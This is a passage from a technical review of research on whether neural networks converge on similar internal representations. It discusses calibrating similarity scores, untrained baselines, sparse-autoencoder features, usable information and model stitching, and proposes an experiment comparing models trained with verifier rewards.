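Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. A layer's width, d, is the number of values it uses to represent each input. If d is larger than the number of inputs, n, even random representations tend to make each input similar only to itself. Two unrelated models then have similar tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, so their CKA score is high. This effect grows roughly in proportion to d/n. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

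Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores, so it is more likely to be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score s then becomes

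calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two small models score 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large models are no more alike than the small ones.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability to predict text.

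| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | all similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape, allowing rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

As language models improve, items that are neighbours in their representations are increasingly also neighbours in those of vision models, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of items becomes more similar. The exact distances between neighbours don't match either. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with large enough video models.

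Most of the original evidence still holds after this correction, because Huh and colleagues based their main results on nearest neighbours and reported only a very weak trend with CKA. Gröger and colleagues therefore say that they are refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. Their result is more of a problem for the argument about contrastive learning, which predicts that the models will agree on every similarity. But that argument assumes an idealised world, and it was only one proposal for what the models might be converging toward.

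Calibration can't show why two models agree. Shuffling the captions measures how much agreement to expect when the inputs are unrelated, but agreement from similar architectures or training text can remain after calibration.

### Similarity before training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main comparisons used the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

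Untrained models with random weights, given the same problems, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, so training made the models less alike on both measures. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so their architecture and the text of the problems must be enough to make models look very similar.

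A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that models may be similar for different reasons before and after training. An untrained network might represent two questions similarly because they share many words, and a trained one because they have similar meanings. Training could then lower the score while making the remaining similarity more meaningful. Shared wording also can't explain the similarity between a language model and a vision model, since the vision model isn't given the words. But the untrained baseline shows that a high score between two language models is weak evidence that training made them converge.

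Usama and Chang then compared hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, with easy ones, which at least ten solved. CKA was higher on the hard problems, at 0.897 compared with 0.830, and nearest-neighbour overlap showed a gap of similar size. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their representations more alike, but the evidence for this is only correlational. They also argue that the Platonic hypothesis predicts the opposite, because models should agree most where they understand reality best. However, the hypothesis compares weaker models with stronger ones, not hard problems with easy ones, so it doesn't quite make that prediction.

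The CKA scores are uncalibrated and may be considerably inflated, because the hard and easy groups each contained only about 200 problems while the models' layers are more than 1,000 units wide. The paper doesn't explain why the trained models average 0.612 in one comparison and at least 0.83 in another. Sample size may be part of the reason, because the lower figure comes from all 800 problems. Nearest-neighbour overlap is less sensitive to width, so it is better evidence for the difference between hard and easy problems.

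Mathematics was an exception. CKA was 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones, so the models were more alike on problems that more of them solved. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways. This would matter for RLVR on mathematics, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing. Small networks can represent even modular addition in different ways, so high similarity between large models doesn't show that they use the same steps.

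### Agreement early in the network

The paper's claim that models represent reasoning differently comes mainly from comparing earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. They divided each model at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA similarity averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and 89 of the 91 model pairs showed a gap of more than 0.40.

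The researchers conclude that the models read a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently. The later layers could also differ because they prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies and ways of starting an answer. The researchers measured activity at the last token of the problem, before the model wrote anything. If a model solves a problem by writing out its reasoning, most of the computation happens after that point.

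In another test, the probe was trained on one model and used to predict whether a different model would be correct. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. The models therefore shared some information about correctness that had little effect on their answers.

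None of this evidence directly contradicts the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns representations and not the steps that use them. But the evidence weakens the case for applying an interpretation of one model's reasoning to another model just because the two models' activity looks similar.

### What the models agree about

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that models agree about which attributes each object has. They assume that a network represents an object by adding together directions for its attributes, such as "animal" or "furry".

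This could explain why neighbours match better than distances do. Suppose a dog shares three attributes with a cat ("animal", "furry" and "pet"), two with a wolf and none with a car. If one model counts each shared attribute as 1, the dog's similarities to the cat, wolf and car are 3, 2 and 0. If another model counts "pet" as 4, they are 6, 2 and 0. Both models rank the three in the same order but place them at different distances. The paper proves more generally that objects that share enough attributes must be close together if the directions for different attributes barely overlap and there is little noise.

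The researchers tested this idea on 30 sets of representations of images and captions, using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 32 to 128 were active for any item. Nearest-neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original representations, especially in comparisons of images with text. The features of different models also matched far better than they did with the items shuffled.

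Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The differences fitted an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the error. This supports the idea that models are estimating the same underlying pattern and get closer to it with more examples.

These results mostly support the Platonic hypothesis, but they suggest that models converge on something narrower than a complete model of reality. A defender could answer that an object's attributes are part of reality, so the hypothesis predicts agreement about them. Bangachev and colleagues also question the explanation based on co-occurrence. A representation with a few thousand dimensions can match the log ratios for billions of items only if those ratios follow an unusually simple pattern, and the researchers know of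 no evidence for such a pattern. The experiments used models with up to 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and different sparse autoencoders can divide the same activity into different features.

Philosophers have questioned whether agreement between models' representations shows anything about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It points out that a probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. An internal state that appears whenever a network is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light, might represent dogs, animals of a certain shape or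 a pattern of light. They say we can decide between these only if we know how the rest of the network uses that state.

Landau and Keren also describe a weaker reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. This reading avoids most of the philosophical difficulty and is closer to what the similarity scores measure. Such convergence would also be enough to help researchers transfer some findings between models.

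### When a shared function implies a shared representation

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows how the information a task requires affects what networks that succeed at it must have in common. Suppose several networks receive a number from 0 to 99 and perform the same task perfectly.

| Task | Information every network must keep | Information that may differ |
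|---|---|---|
| Say whether the number is odd or even | whether it is odd or even | everything else |
| Give the last digit | the last digit | the first digit |
| Repeat the whole number | both digits | none |

Two networks that keep the same information about a number's last digit also keep the same information about whether the number is odd or even, but the reverse isn't true. More generally, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task whose answer follows from it. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the entire input, so two representations that contain equal information for that task contain equal information for every task that depends only on the input.

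In practice, information helps only if the rest of the network can use it. The paper measures this by choosing a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation Z contains about an answer Y is

H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees Z. The result about coarser tasks still holds if V also includes predictors that convert the detailed answer into the coarser one.

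Whether two representations count as similar depends on which maps V includes. The adding network from the section on proofs and its altered version are equivalent if V includes all linear maps, but not if it includes only rotations. So a model trained on a task that requires all the input information can still represent that information in different formats, unless something else restricts the format.

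Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image-recognition networks by stitching them together. Stitching means training a simple layer to convert one network's activity into a form that the rest of another network can use. They compared how well stitching worked for 100 detailed categories and for 20 broader ones. With rare exceptions, similarity was at least as high on the broader categories. Networks with very similar representations could nearly always use each other's activity, but many networks with dissimilar representations could too. They compared only networks of the same general type and did not test transformers.

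This result suggests that answer matching constrains a model's representation less than pretraining does. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about ten bits to store, while the problem may be several sentences long. A network can discard everything but the answer by the end of its computation, although it may need more information before then. A model has to keep much more information about the preceding text to predict the next word well across many kinds of text. A proof checker requires a longer output, but two provers can pass with different proofs.

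### Separating the task from shared training

If language models have similar representations, the cause could be the world their training text describes, the text itself, or the architecture and training method most of them share. Huh and colleagues add that developers often want models to think like people and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could also make models more alike.

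Some comparisons provide evidence about these causes. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but further training to classify images reduced the match. The comparison used the same images throughout, so the training objective must have made the difference. Bangachev and colleagues found across 435 pairs of representations that training on text strongly increased agreement between two models, while a text objective paired with an image objective reduced it. Usama and Chang cite a finding by Zeyu Li and colleagues that overlap between models' datasets and tasks makes their representations more similar.

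Comparisons between language models and vision models are the best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis because they remove some of the shared influences. But many vision models are also transformers, and people chose which photographs to publish and which details to mention in captions. Agreement between the models' representations could partly reflect those choices.

None of these studies compares models trained mainly with verifier rewards. An experiment to fill this gap should start from several base models with different architectures and training text, because RLVR models from the same base model would probably be similar whatever the reward, as the concept directions in Wu and Tang's models were. It would train one copy of each base model with the same verifier and another with random rewards. If the verifier made the models more alike than random rewards did, that would be evidence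 that the task had shaped their representations.
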